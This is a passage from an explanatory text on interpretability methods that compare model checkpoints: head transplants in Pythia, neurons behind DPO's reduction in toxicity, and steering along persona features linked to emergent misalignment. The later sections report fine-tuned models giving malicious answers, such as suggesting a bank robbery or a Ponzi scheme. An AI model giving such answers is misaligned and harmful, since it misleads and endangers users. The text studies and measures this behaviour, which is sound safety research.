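Dahiya and Blondin first looked for where in the sentence the problem arises. In layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, they replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the stream from the same sentence where that name was "Alice". At the floor, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, it lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333. A random vector of the same length had almost exactly the same effects, so they came from disrupting the information at the second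 name, not from inserting "Alice". Removing that information improved the model's performance early in training and harmed it later. Random replacements at three other positions also had large effects, but none of these effects changed sign.

An obvious possible cause of the wrong preference is the information that the name has occurred before. *Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract on the same reversal, reports that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) detects the repetition at this position with 99% accuracy during the dip. However, a probe reaches about 89% even on a network with random weights. Dahiya and Blondin found the direction that separates repeated from unrepeated names and subtracted it from the activations at the lowest point of the dip. Accuracy should have risen if this direction were causing the wrong preference, but it fell from 31.7% to 29.0%,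 and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions made little difference. The model does represent the repetition, but this direction does not cause the wrong preference.

### The heads that copy the wrong name

At least some of the components responsible are attention heads that copy the repeated name to the output. To find them, the researchers ablated each head separately at the floor and kept those whose removal shifted the output towards the right name. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, then fixed the list at 21 of the 160M model's 144 heads. For the test, they replaced the outputs of all 21 heads at the last word with each head's average output over prompts in which no name repeats. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts, so the result could not come from reusing the same examples.

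The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, it added only 0.18. To check that the heads copy names, the researchers changed only the information that the heads read at the first "John", so that it stood for another name. In the official 160M model, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3, which would not have happened if the heads merely favoured repeated names.

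To test whether similar heads would have had the same effect, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets of the same size, matching each selected head with another from the same layer that had similar attention to the names and a similar output. In the official 160M model, the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092 on these test prompts, while no control set improved it by more than 0.056. In the separately trained model, the selected heads barely outperformed the best control set, adding 0.319 compared with 0.316. On a stricter measure that also includes an unrelated third name, at least one control set beat the selected heads.

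These heads would be easy to miss in the finished model, where the same replacement has a much smaller effect and no longer consistently helps.

### Transplanting the suppressing head

The recovery involves a different head. At the final checkpoint, the researchers ablated each head separately and picked the one whose removal reduced the logit difference most. In the 160M model this is head 8.9. From the last word, it directs 93% of its attention to the second "John", and its output lowers John's logit. When accuracy is lowest, the same head directs less than 1% of its attention there. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovers, it directs 85% there.

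That evidence is only about timing, and many other things changed in those thousand steps. So Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the final weights of this head, and of its counterparts in the larger models, into the floor checkpoints.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Floor with the final version of the head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
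| Final checkpoint | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Final checkpoint with the head ablated | +1.131 | +1.337 | +1.634 |
| Gap closed by transplanting the head | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Gap closed by transplanting eight other heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| Loss from ablating the head, as a share of the gap | 59% | 46% | 42% |

One head's weights were enough to change the wrong preference to the right one at all three sizes, raising accuracy to between 69% and 89%. The fifth row gives the head's insertion share.

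The eight-head control shows that inserting mature weights does not automatically help, even in larger quantities. It is a weaker test of whether the suppressing head is special, because the researchers drew the eight heads at random after excluding the twenty that most directly favour the right name, which are the most likely rivals. When they added eight of the strongest such heads to the transplant in the 410M model, the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9% to 88.1%. They do not report how much of the gap those eight would close without the suppressing head, so the extra 20 points are not an insertion share for them.

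Activation grafts allowed a control that was closer in size. The researchers inserted the suppressing head's final output into the floor model, then did the same with a control head whose output was about as large. In the 160M model, the suppressing head raised the logit difference by 0.583 and the control head raised it by 0.013. In the 410M model, the suppressing head raised it by 0.752 and the control head lowered it by 0.351. The researchers did not run this test on the 1B model.

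The grafts gained much less than the transplants, roughly 13% of the gap in the 160M model and 20% in the 410M model. The paper treats them as separate experiments and does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a transplanted head responds to the early model's strong preference for "John" and counteracts it more strongly than it does in the final model, while a stored output is fixed.

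To test whether the early head was already computing the right thing but too weakly, the researchers multiplied its output at the floor by up to 16. Accuracy in the 160M model rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%, and the 410M model also stayed well below chance. The final head must therefore compute something different from the early one.

### Comparing the transplant with an ablation

The last row of the table divides the loss from ablation by the same gap, so it can be compared with the insertion shares. In the 160M model, the final checkpoint loses 59% of the gap without the head, while the floor gains only 35% with it, as expected if the head works together with parts that develop later. In the 410M model, the loss is 46% and the gain is 68%, possibly because other components can partly replace the head. In the 1B model, the two figures are nearly equal.

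This comparison is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't report the reverse transplant, which would put the head's floor version into the final model. Ablation instead inserts the head's average output over prompts and word positions, which may not resemble what the floor version would produce there. The head was also chosen for having the largest ablation effect at the final checkpoint, without regard to the transplant result, so the ablation effect may be slightly inflated. A difference of two points between the shares therefore means little. Gaps of more than 20 points in opposite directions are harder to dismiss, but a reverse transplant would settle the matter with little extra effort.

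### Which claims the case supports

The ablation supports a claim about the final model, and the transplant one about the difference between two checkpoints. Neither shows what would have happened in training if the suppressing head had never formed. Another head might have learned to suppress the repeated name instead. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, different heads end up doing this (10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other), although in both models the head has almost no effect early in training and a large one by the end.

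Dahiya and Blondin also concede that they have not explained why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. They point out that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

The researchers also trained some small models from scratch. In one artificial task, the model reads three symbols and usually has to repeat the last one. In 2% to 10% of cases, the last symbol matches the first, and the right answer is the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these exceptions. In nine of them, disrupting the repeated symbol helped early in training and hurt later. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to produce the pattern. The researchers do not claim that these networks contain the same kinds of heads as Pythia.

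The pattern does not appear everywhere in language either. In subject-verb agreement, replacing the activation at a distracting noun had a small positive effect at every checkpoint tested.

### A part in a network it was not trained with

The main objection to all these experiments is that the hybrid model never existed during training. A head moved from a late checkpoint into an early one reads a residual stream written by earlier versions of the components around it. The signals it needs may be missing, or they may lie along directions it no longer reads. It may also receive inputs unlike any it received in training, and its response to them may be poor evidence of its normal function.

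A failed transplant is therefore hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their copied heads still read inputs from the receiving model, so they limit their conclusion to the heads' query and output weights. A failed graft is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that grafting short stretches of the residual stream between checkpoints that do addition did not support a simple account of how post-training had changed the way digits are carried. The paper notes that this does not show that the network lacks the information.

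Successful swaps also need careful interpretation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the researchers joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and found that the hybrid's judgements overshot. They could not tell whether the overshoot was related to the change they were studying, because the judgements were close to chance, where any small disturbance can reorder the results. They had not run a control on an unchanged judgement that was also close to chance.

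The suppressing head in Pythia depends on the layers below it. In the final 160M model, replacing the output of the first MLP with its output for a sentence without repetition cut the head's attention to the second name from 0.93 to 0.68. The transplant worked anyway, so the floor model must already have supplied enough of the input the head depends on. For this head, the objection doesn't account for the improvement, and probably means that 35% understates what the head could do with better inputs.

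One can also measure how much a part depends on its original surroundings. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split each model into lower and upper layers and ran all four combinations of a base model and a fine-tuned descendant. Let $Y$ be the logit of the token that the descendant prefers minus the logit of the token that the base prefers. The effect of the descendant's upper layers is then

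$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(\text{base lower, new upper}) - Y(\text{base lower, base upper})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = Y(\text{new lower, new upper}) - Y(\text{new lower, base upper})$$

The first is an insertion effect and the second is a removal effect, so $\Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$ is the interaction term from earlier, before dividing by the total change. If the objection applies to a given model, this difference should be large and positive.

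In some models, the effect of the new upper layers depends on which lower layers they are paired with. Averaged over five families of instruction-tuned models, the new upper layers added 2.44 logits with their own lower layers but only 0.76 with the base model's. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, the corresponding figures on mathematical prompts were 3.28 and 3.43, so its upper layers worked at least as well with lower layers that had not been trained on the fine-tuning data. Zhou also checked whether the instruction-tuned models had merely rotated their residual streams. Correcting for a shared rotation left the average interaction practically unchanged, at about 1.6 logits.

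These released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair was asked for the format in ordinary words, and the other with a made-up code. Both learned the task almost perfectly, but the interaction was larger with the made-up code in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.6 logits in one base model and 4.2 in another. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ in how well their components work when moved between checkpoints, which is a good reason to exchange the component in both directions.

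## Measuring how much of a change a component explains: preference training and toxicity

Transplanting a single attention head closed 35% to 68% of the gap in the indirect object task. But a component that looks like the obvious explanation can also explain very little of a change. The best-documented example is preference training with DPO, which makes a model write fewer insults and swear words. One group of researchers attributed this to reduced activity in a few neurons, and another group then measured how much of the fall in toxicity those neurons account for.

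### The toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. The output of an MLP is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the neuron's detecting (key) and writing (value) vectors. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or zero. Its output, the activation $m_i$, scales the value vector. Some value vectors promote recognisable groups of words. For example, the tokens that neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes most are nearly all swear words or terms like "garbage".

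To find more neurons of this kind, the researchers trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input is the last layer's residual stream, averaged over the text, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights give a direction $W$ that represents toxicity. The projection of a value vector onto the probe, $v_i \cdot W / \lVert W \rVert$, measures how far the vector extends in that direction. The researchers selected the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with the probe.

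An automated tool scored the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium's responses to 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The average score was 0.453 before DPO and 0.208 after it. Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the last layer of the original model lowered the score to 0.305, achieving about 60% of DPO's reduction.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the average activations of the toxic neurons fell. In Lee and colleagues' account, tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers add up to an "offset" in the residual stream, so that the stream no longer matches the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. They concluded that the model's earlier capabilities "are not removed, but rather bypassed". The first version of their paper covered only GPT-2 Medium.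 They later added Llama 2 and did not find this offset there. Instead, they found that the model's gates (extra factors that scale each neuron's activation) "turn off" the toxic neurons.

According to this explanation, training changes the weights of many neurons, but these changes affect behaviour through only a few. The main evidence for the second claim is that the researchers could bring the toxicity back. Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten raised the DPO model's toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's. In Llama 2, reactivating as few as eight neurons restored 36% of the lost toxicity, and another way of amplifying toxic neurons restored 48%.

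However, multiplying a key vector by ten does not return a neuron to its state before DPO. If its input $k_i \cdot x$ fell from 3 to 1 during training, the multiplication raises it to 10 rather than back to 3. The experiment shows that these neurons can still make the model toxic, possibly at strengths they never had in the original model. It doesn't show how much of the reduction in toxicity came from their lower activations.

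### A quarter of the change at most

Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured that share in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, is a co-author. They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. Then, as an insertion test, they set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and left everything else unchanged. They doubled the number of toxic neurons to 256 to allow for the larger models, and report similar results with 128.

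Using a different toxicity scorer from Lee's team, they found that DPO reduced GPT-2 Medium's score from 0.545 to 0.210. With the 256 neurons patched, the original model scored 0.465. The insertion share is therefore

$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} \approx 23.9\%$$

The same calculation gives 3.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.5% for Gemma-2-2B and 16.5% for Mistral-7B. A narrower set of neurons, those whose ten most promoted tokens include at least one that GPT-4o classified as toxic, gives 19.7% for GPT-2 Medium (59 neurons) and less than 2% for each of the other three models.

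The smallest of these shares may not differ from zero. Patching lowered Gemma's average score by only 0.006. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error of an average over 1,199 prompts is about 0.012. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller because both averages use the same prompts, but the paper's table of scores gives no confidence intervals.

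In every model tested, changing the toxic neurons as DPO did reproduces at most a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The neurons would still pass many of the usual tests for a good explanation, because their meaning is clear, DPO changes them in the expected direction, and stimulating them makes the model toxic. In Lee's experiment, subtracting one value vector could produce 60% of the reduction, but this only shows that DPO could have worked that way.

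A share of 24% is still large for 256 neurons, which are 0.26% of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 MLP neurons. A low insertion share can also be consistent with the finding that reactivating toxic neurons restores toxicity. Suppose a prompt leads to an insult whenever either the toxic neurons or some other mechanism is active. To prevent the insult, DPO has to turn off both, as in the earlier toy case where both changes are necessary, so the toxic neurons have an insertion share of 0 and a removal share of 1.

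Neither team measured the removal share. A high removal share would support a weaker version of Lee's explanation, in which lower activation of the toxic neurons is necessary for the reduction in toxicity but far from sufficient.

Estimates for GPT-2-style "dampened toxic neurons" also varied before the 2025 paper. Yang, Sondej and colleagues attributed 4.9% of the reduction to them in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024) and 31.8% in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024). Both estimates are based on projections onto the probe, not changes in toxicity scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 23.9%. By all three estimates, most of the reduction comes from something other than these neurons.

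### Half the network as an explanation

To account for the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction had fallen:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{before}} v_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}} v_i^{\text{after}}\right) \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron now adds less toxicity, or more of its opposite. For example, if a neuron's value vector has a projection of 0.5 and its activation falls from 0.10 to 0.06, then $\Delta_i = 0.02$. A neuron with a projection of −0.5 has the same $\Delta_i$ if its activation rises from −0.10 to −0.06. The negative activation flips the anti-toxic vector towards toxicity, so an activation closer to zero adds less toxicity.

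The researchers sorted all neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. They patched the groups one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place. The table shows their toxicity scores converted into insertion shares.

| Neurons set to their average after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
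|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic value vector, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| + anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| + toxic, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| + anti-toxic, positive (all four groups) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Neurons in the four groups, out of all MLP neurons | 58% | 53% | 52% | 52% |

The four groups together come close to DPO's effect or exceed it. But they hardly localise the change, because they contain more than half of all MLP neurons. They cover every combination of the two signs, so together they consist of all the neurons whose output moved away from toxicity. The result does suggest that changes in MLP activations are enough to produce most of the reduction in toxicity, even when no attention outputs are copied from the DPO model.

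The way the researchers selected the neurons is a bigger problem. Suppose DPO had changed every activation at random, with no overall effect on toxicity. About half the changes would still have reduced the projection, and the other half would have cancelled them out. Patching only the changes that reduced the projection would push the model away from toxicity and could still yield a large share.

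This possibility is serious here because Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the probe (0.001 to 0.004). They describe the changes as largely random. They also report that toxic-aligned neurons in the four groups became less active and anti-toxic ones more active. But the value vectors barely changed, so this pattern follows from selecting neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$. A useful control would be to add random changes of the same size to the activations, select the half that reduces the projection, and patch that half.

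The team's own method for editing activations comes close to such a control. Without using any activations from the DPO model, they shifted 55% of the neurons by 1% each in the direction that reduces toxicity. Toxicity scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as after DPO or lower. The researchers see this as validating their understanding of DPO. But an artificial pattern of small shifts reproduced the reduction as well as DPO's actual shifts did, so reproducing it is weak evidence about what DPO did.

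The explanation fits the total effect better than the effects of the individual groups. In Llama, all four groups contribute about equally to the fall in projection. But patching the first group, of about 61,000 neurons, reduced toxicity by no more than patching the 256 toxic neurons, while patching the last group added 44 percentage points to the reduction. The order of patching matters when components interact, so these increments don't measure each group's separate contribution. They still show that equal changes along the probe need not produce equal changes in behaviour.

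### Shares above 100%

In GPT-2 Medium, patching the four groups of neurons lowered the toxicity score by 0.406, compared with 0.335 for DPO, a share of 121%. The patched model is therefore less toxic than the fully trained one, for which there are several possible reasons. The share does not mean that the neurons explain more than the whole change.

Other changes may work in the opposite direction. When Yang and colleagues patched all the remaining MLP neurons instead, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity rose from 0.545 to 0.853, an insertion share of −92%. The other three models also became more toxic. The team's explanation for why their patch could outperform DPO is that it leaves out these opposing changes. The two sets together contain every MLP neuron, but their shares, 121% and −92%, add up to only 29%. The remaining 71 points could reflect interactions between the sets, changes in attention,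 or the inaccuracy of the patch itself. Patching all MLP neurons together would help separate these possibilities, but the results tables do not include that experiment.

The patch may also reduce toxicity by making the text worse. The researchers measured quality with an F1 score, which reflects how many words a continuation shares with the real continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. In GPT-2 Medium, patching all four groups lowered the score from 0.193 to 0.170, while after DPO it was 0.195. Patching also lowered the score by about 8% in Llama and Gemma, where DPO lowered it by less than 2%. Part of the overshoot may therefore come from damage to the text that DPO did not cause.

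Patching with averages is another source of error. A neuron might have an activation of 5 on one token in 50 and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.1. If DPO reduces the peak to 3, the new average is 0.06. The patch sets the activation to 0.06 on every token, which nearly eliminates a peak that DPO only reduced. It also makes the neuron slightly active on tokens where its activation should be 0. Patching the same neurons with their averages from before DPO would show how much of the effect comes from holding them constant.

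GPT-2 Medium's log perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed at 3.08 with half of all neurons patched. This is surprising because holding that many neurons constant should damage a language model badly. The paper describes the patch as setting activations to averages, but the code may have shifted them by an average difference instead. Readers need to know which it did before interpreting any of the shares.

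The denominator of these percentages, the drop in toxicity score after DPO, is also uncertain. Mistral's score after DPO is 0.191 in the main table but 0.221 in an appendix to the June 2025 version. Using 0.221 raises the four groups' share from 117% to 129%, and the 256 toxic neurons' share from 16.5% to 18.2%.

### Between a few neurons and half of them

An explanation can involve fewer neurons than the four groups but more than the toxic neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) studied how DPO makes models safer, and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. Patching the top 20,000 recovered over 90% of DPO's safety gain, and occasionally over 100%, in models that had already received supervised fine-tuning. These are 5.7% of all neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

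Patching enough neurons will always restore the behaviour, as the paper acknowledges, so it compares the selected neurons with random sets that have the same number in each layer. It concludes that safety depends on the selected ones. This comparison makes its claim of localisation stronger than that of the four groups. But safety is a different behaviour from toxicity on these prompts, so the result does not show that a similarly small set would explain the fall in toxicity.

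More recent work supports the view that DPO spreads its changes widely. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with REPO, a method designed to erase toxic representations. REPO's changes were concentrated in deeper layers and on the toxic tokens themselves, while DPO's were smaller and spread over more tokens and layers. The paper measured where activations changed, not how much each change reduced toxicity, so its results don't give the share of the reduction due to each change. They do suggest that the spread is a property of DPO and isn't necessary for reducing toxicity. Lee and colleagues had suspected this in 2024, and proposed that DPO makes small changes everywhere because its objective discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

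## Steering along features that training changed

In the toxicity experiments, researchers amplified a few neurons and made a detoxified model produce insults again, but this did not show how much of DPO's effect those neurons explained. A similar argument, based on steering, is common in work that compares features between checkpoints:

1. A feature is more active after training than before.
2. Adding its direction to the earlier model's activations produces the new behaviour.
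3. Subtracting the direction from the later model's activations removes the behaviour.
4. Therefore the feature explains what training changed.

All three premises can be true and the conclusion false. Suppose fine-tuning shortens a chat model's answers by teaching it to leave out examples, and a feature for rudeness happens to rise slightly. Rude replies tend to be curt, so adding the rudeness feature to the original model would probably shorten its answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model might lengthen them, even though training shortened the answers by removing examples.

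Adding a direction shows that the earlier model can produce the behaviour by that route, but not that training used it. Subtracting the direction shows at most that the behaviour depends on it at the later checkpoint, which is a support claim. Subtraction is weaker evidence for this claim than ablation, because nothing fixes how much to subtract. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the researcher subtracts 10, the activation becomes −8, a value that may never occur at either checkpoint. A subtraction this large could remove the behaviour even if the behaviour never depended on the feature.

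Neither test gives a share of the difference, because the researcher chooses how strongly to steer. To measure an insertion share, she would have to add exactly as much of the feature at each token as training did. Instead, researchers usually look for the strength that changes the behaviour most while the text stays coherent.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others discovered that fine-tuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery,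 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers measured this behaviour as the percentage of answers to 44 such prompts that a grading model judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

To find the features involved, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They averaged each feature's activation over the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models. Then they steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. They tested the best 40 at a range of strengths, and for each feature kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. From these 40 they selected the ten that produced the most misalignment.

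The most effective of the ten features, called the toxic persona, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play such a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Of the ten features that steered best, the toxic persona ranked only tenth by increase in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. None of the nine features whose activation increased most was therefore among the ten that steered best.

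The feature can also become more active without the behaviour appearing. When 5% of the training examples were wrong, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the share of wrong examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature is therefore useful as an early warning, but a rise in its activation is not enough to establish that it changed the behaviour.

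The team also compared the kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors, while models trained on bad advice often produced more of both. If one feature accounted for the whole change in a fine-tuned model, steering with it should have reproduced that model's mixture of misbehaviour, but no single feature did this for any of the models.

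The team also added the toxic persona feature to the original model, without training it, and measured the model's loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Since training favours changes that reduce the loss, this helps to explain why fine-tuning on wrong advice would increase the feature's activation. It doesn't show that misalignment would not have developed without the feature, because other features may also reduce the loss.

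### When steering does more than training did

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on sound advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field alone would cancel out. From the features that differed most, they chose 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment.

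Features drawn at random from those whose activations changed most almost never caused misalignment when used for steering. In the three models with this control, random features reached average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20% at their best steering strength, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning. That choice therefore made steering more effective, but in all four models a feature's rank by activation change did not predict how well it steered.

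Steering Gemma 3 27B along one feature, "harmful jailbreak persona", raised its misalignment rate to 62%. Fine-tuning the model on harmful advice had raised the rate to 35% at most. If the steering result were an insertion share, this feature would explain about 177% of the change. The figure is this high because the team chose the steering strength that produced the most misalignment, without requiring it to match what fine-tuning had done.

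Experiments that suppress misalignment are no easier to interpret than those that induce it. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions. Adding features that fine-tuning had weakened often worked well. In Gemma 2, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%, but it seems unlikely that the weakening of this feature was the main reason the model had become malicious.

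The same problem occurs in GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features whose activation had fallen most. The feature that fell most, named the assistant persona in the post, is most active at the marker that opens the model's reply. Adding this feature reduced the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

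Subtracting the toxic persona suppresses misalignment, and so does adding the assistant persona. If we treated the amount of suppression as a feature's share of the change, each feature could get credit for most of the change, and the shares could add up to well over 100%. Removal shares can also total more than 100% when a behaviour needs several changes at once. But here the steering strength was again 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, regardless of how far the feature had fallen, so steering may have overridden whatever was causing the misalignment.

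Many of the features that restored good behaviour produced little bad behaviour when OpenAI subtracted them from the original model. The post describes them as protective, in contrast to persona features that drive misalignment. Requiring a feature to pass both steering tests would exclude the protective features, although weakening them may well be part of what fine-tuning did.

### Ranking features by change or by effect

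Since Wang's team steered only with features whose activation had risen sharply, their search could miss a feature that rose less but mattered more. Two members of the team addressed this later. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's output. They approximated each effect with a gradient, as Tigges and colleagues did for connections:

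$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a given completion with respect to the activations. Suppose the activations extend 3 units along the feature's direction, compared with 1 on average, and each extra unit reduces the loss by 0.2 nats. Then $\delta$ is 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4 nats.

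The researchers averaged $\delta$ over the prompt and subtracted its value for a well-behaved completion from its value for a misaligned completion of the same prompt. They did this for 35 pairs of completions from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They then steered with the 100 features that had the largest estimated effects and with the 100 whose activation differed most from that of an aligned model. More features in the first group could steer towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have.

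The same feature had the largest estimated effect in both cases. It fires on heated political argument, and the researchers call it "provocative". Adding it to aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature in either group.

This comparison slightly favours the new method. As Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out, a gradient finds features that could cause a completion, while their estimate also requires the feature to have been active. Steering tests only what a feature could cause, so success at steering confirms the gradient half of the estimate but gives little evidence about whether the feature caused the original misaligned answers.

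The estimate also uses only the misaligned model, so it is evidence about a support claim. A feature that contributed equally before fine-tuning could still score highly. Ranking by activation change has the opposite weakness, because a feature can rank highly even if its change didn't matter. One could combine the two by replacing $\bar a$ in the formula with the earlier checkpoint's activation on the same text. If the change were small enough for the gradient to remain accurate, the result would approximate the effect of putting the feature's earlier activation into the later model. Dividing this by the total change would give an estimated removal share. The two researchers did not try this.

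### Steering the model from before training

If steering the original model produces the new behaviour, the ability may already have been there, and training may only have switched it on. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with features from a new kind of crosscoder.

The bias of BatchTopK crosscoders towards shared features is a particular problem after narrow fine-tuning, because the changes are small and representing them barely improves the reconstruction. Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a term to the loss:

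$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\rVert^2$$

This term penalises the crosscoder for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations. The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave these out of the sum, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. To make the difference larger, they also include 200,000 prompts, half with answers from the base model and half from the fine-tuned one, and run both models on all of them.

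They tested ten fine-tuned models. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas abortion vote. Another had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and the last had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

For each model, the team examined the three non-shared features with the most unequal decoder norms. In all ten models, at least one of these features passed their tests, which combined steering with a check of the texts that activate the feature most. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one version). When the team ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model, no feature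 stood out, so the extra term did not produce false differences in this test.

Adding the main feature to the base model caused misalignment more effectively than subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned model suppressed it. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model already had an inactive capability for misalignment.

Their cake experiment shows why that doesn't follow from steering alone. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said no. With the feature added, it said yes. But the fine-tuned model had learned this false claim from artificial documents, so the base model is unlikely to have believed it already. The added direction may have supplied the claim, or made the model more willing to agree with claims about baking. In either case, the experiment shows that the base model's later layers can turn this direction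 into the behaviour, but doesn't show whether the base model ever produced the direction itself.

There is better evidence that the toxic persona existed before fine-tuning. Wang's team trained their SAE only on the base model, where the feature already fires on the words of unpleasant characters. For the cat-loving model, steering the base model did not reproduce the behaviour learned in training. The steered model talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, and expressed affection for elephants as well as cats.

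### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Kassem's team compared their crosscoder with a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary. Its developers ran ordinary web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples.

The text was unrelated to the training, but the average difference in activations still revealed the subject of the training. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, converting the difference into tokens gave words such as "Cake" and "Culinary". Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations during unrelated requests made its answers resemble the training data in content and style. Using these clues and five exchanges with the models, an AI agent identified the general subject of the training for 97% of 33 models. An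 agent without the clues did so for 12%, even with 50 exchanges.

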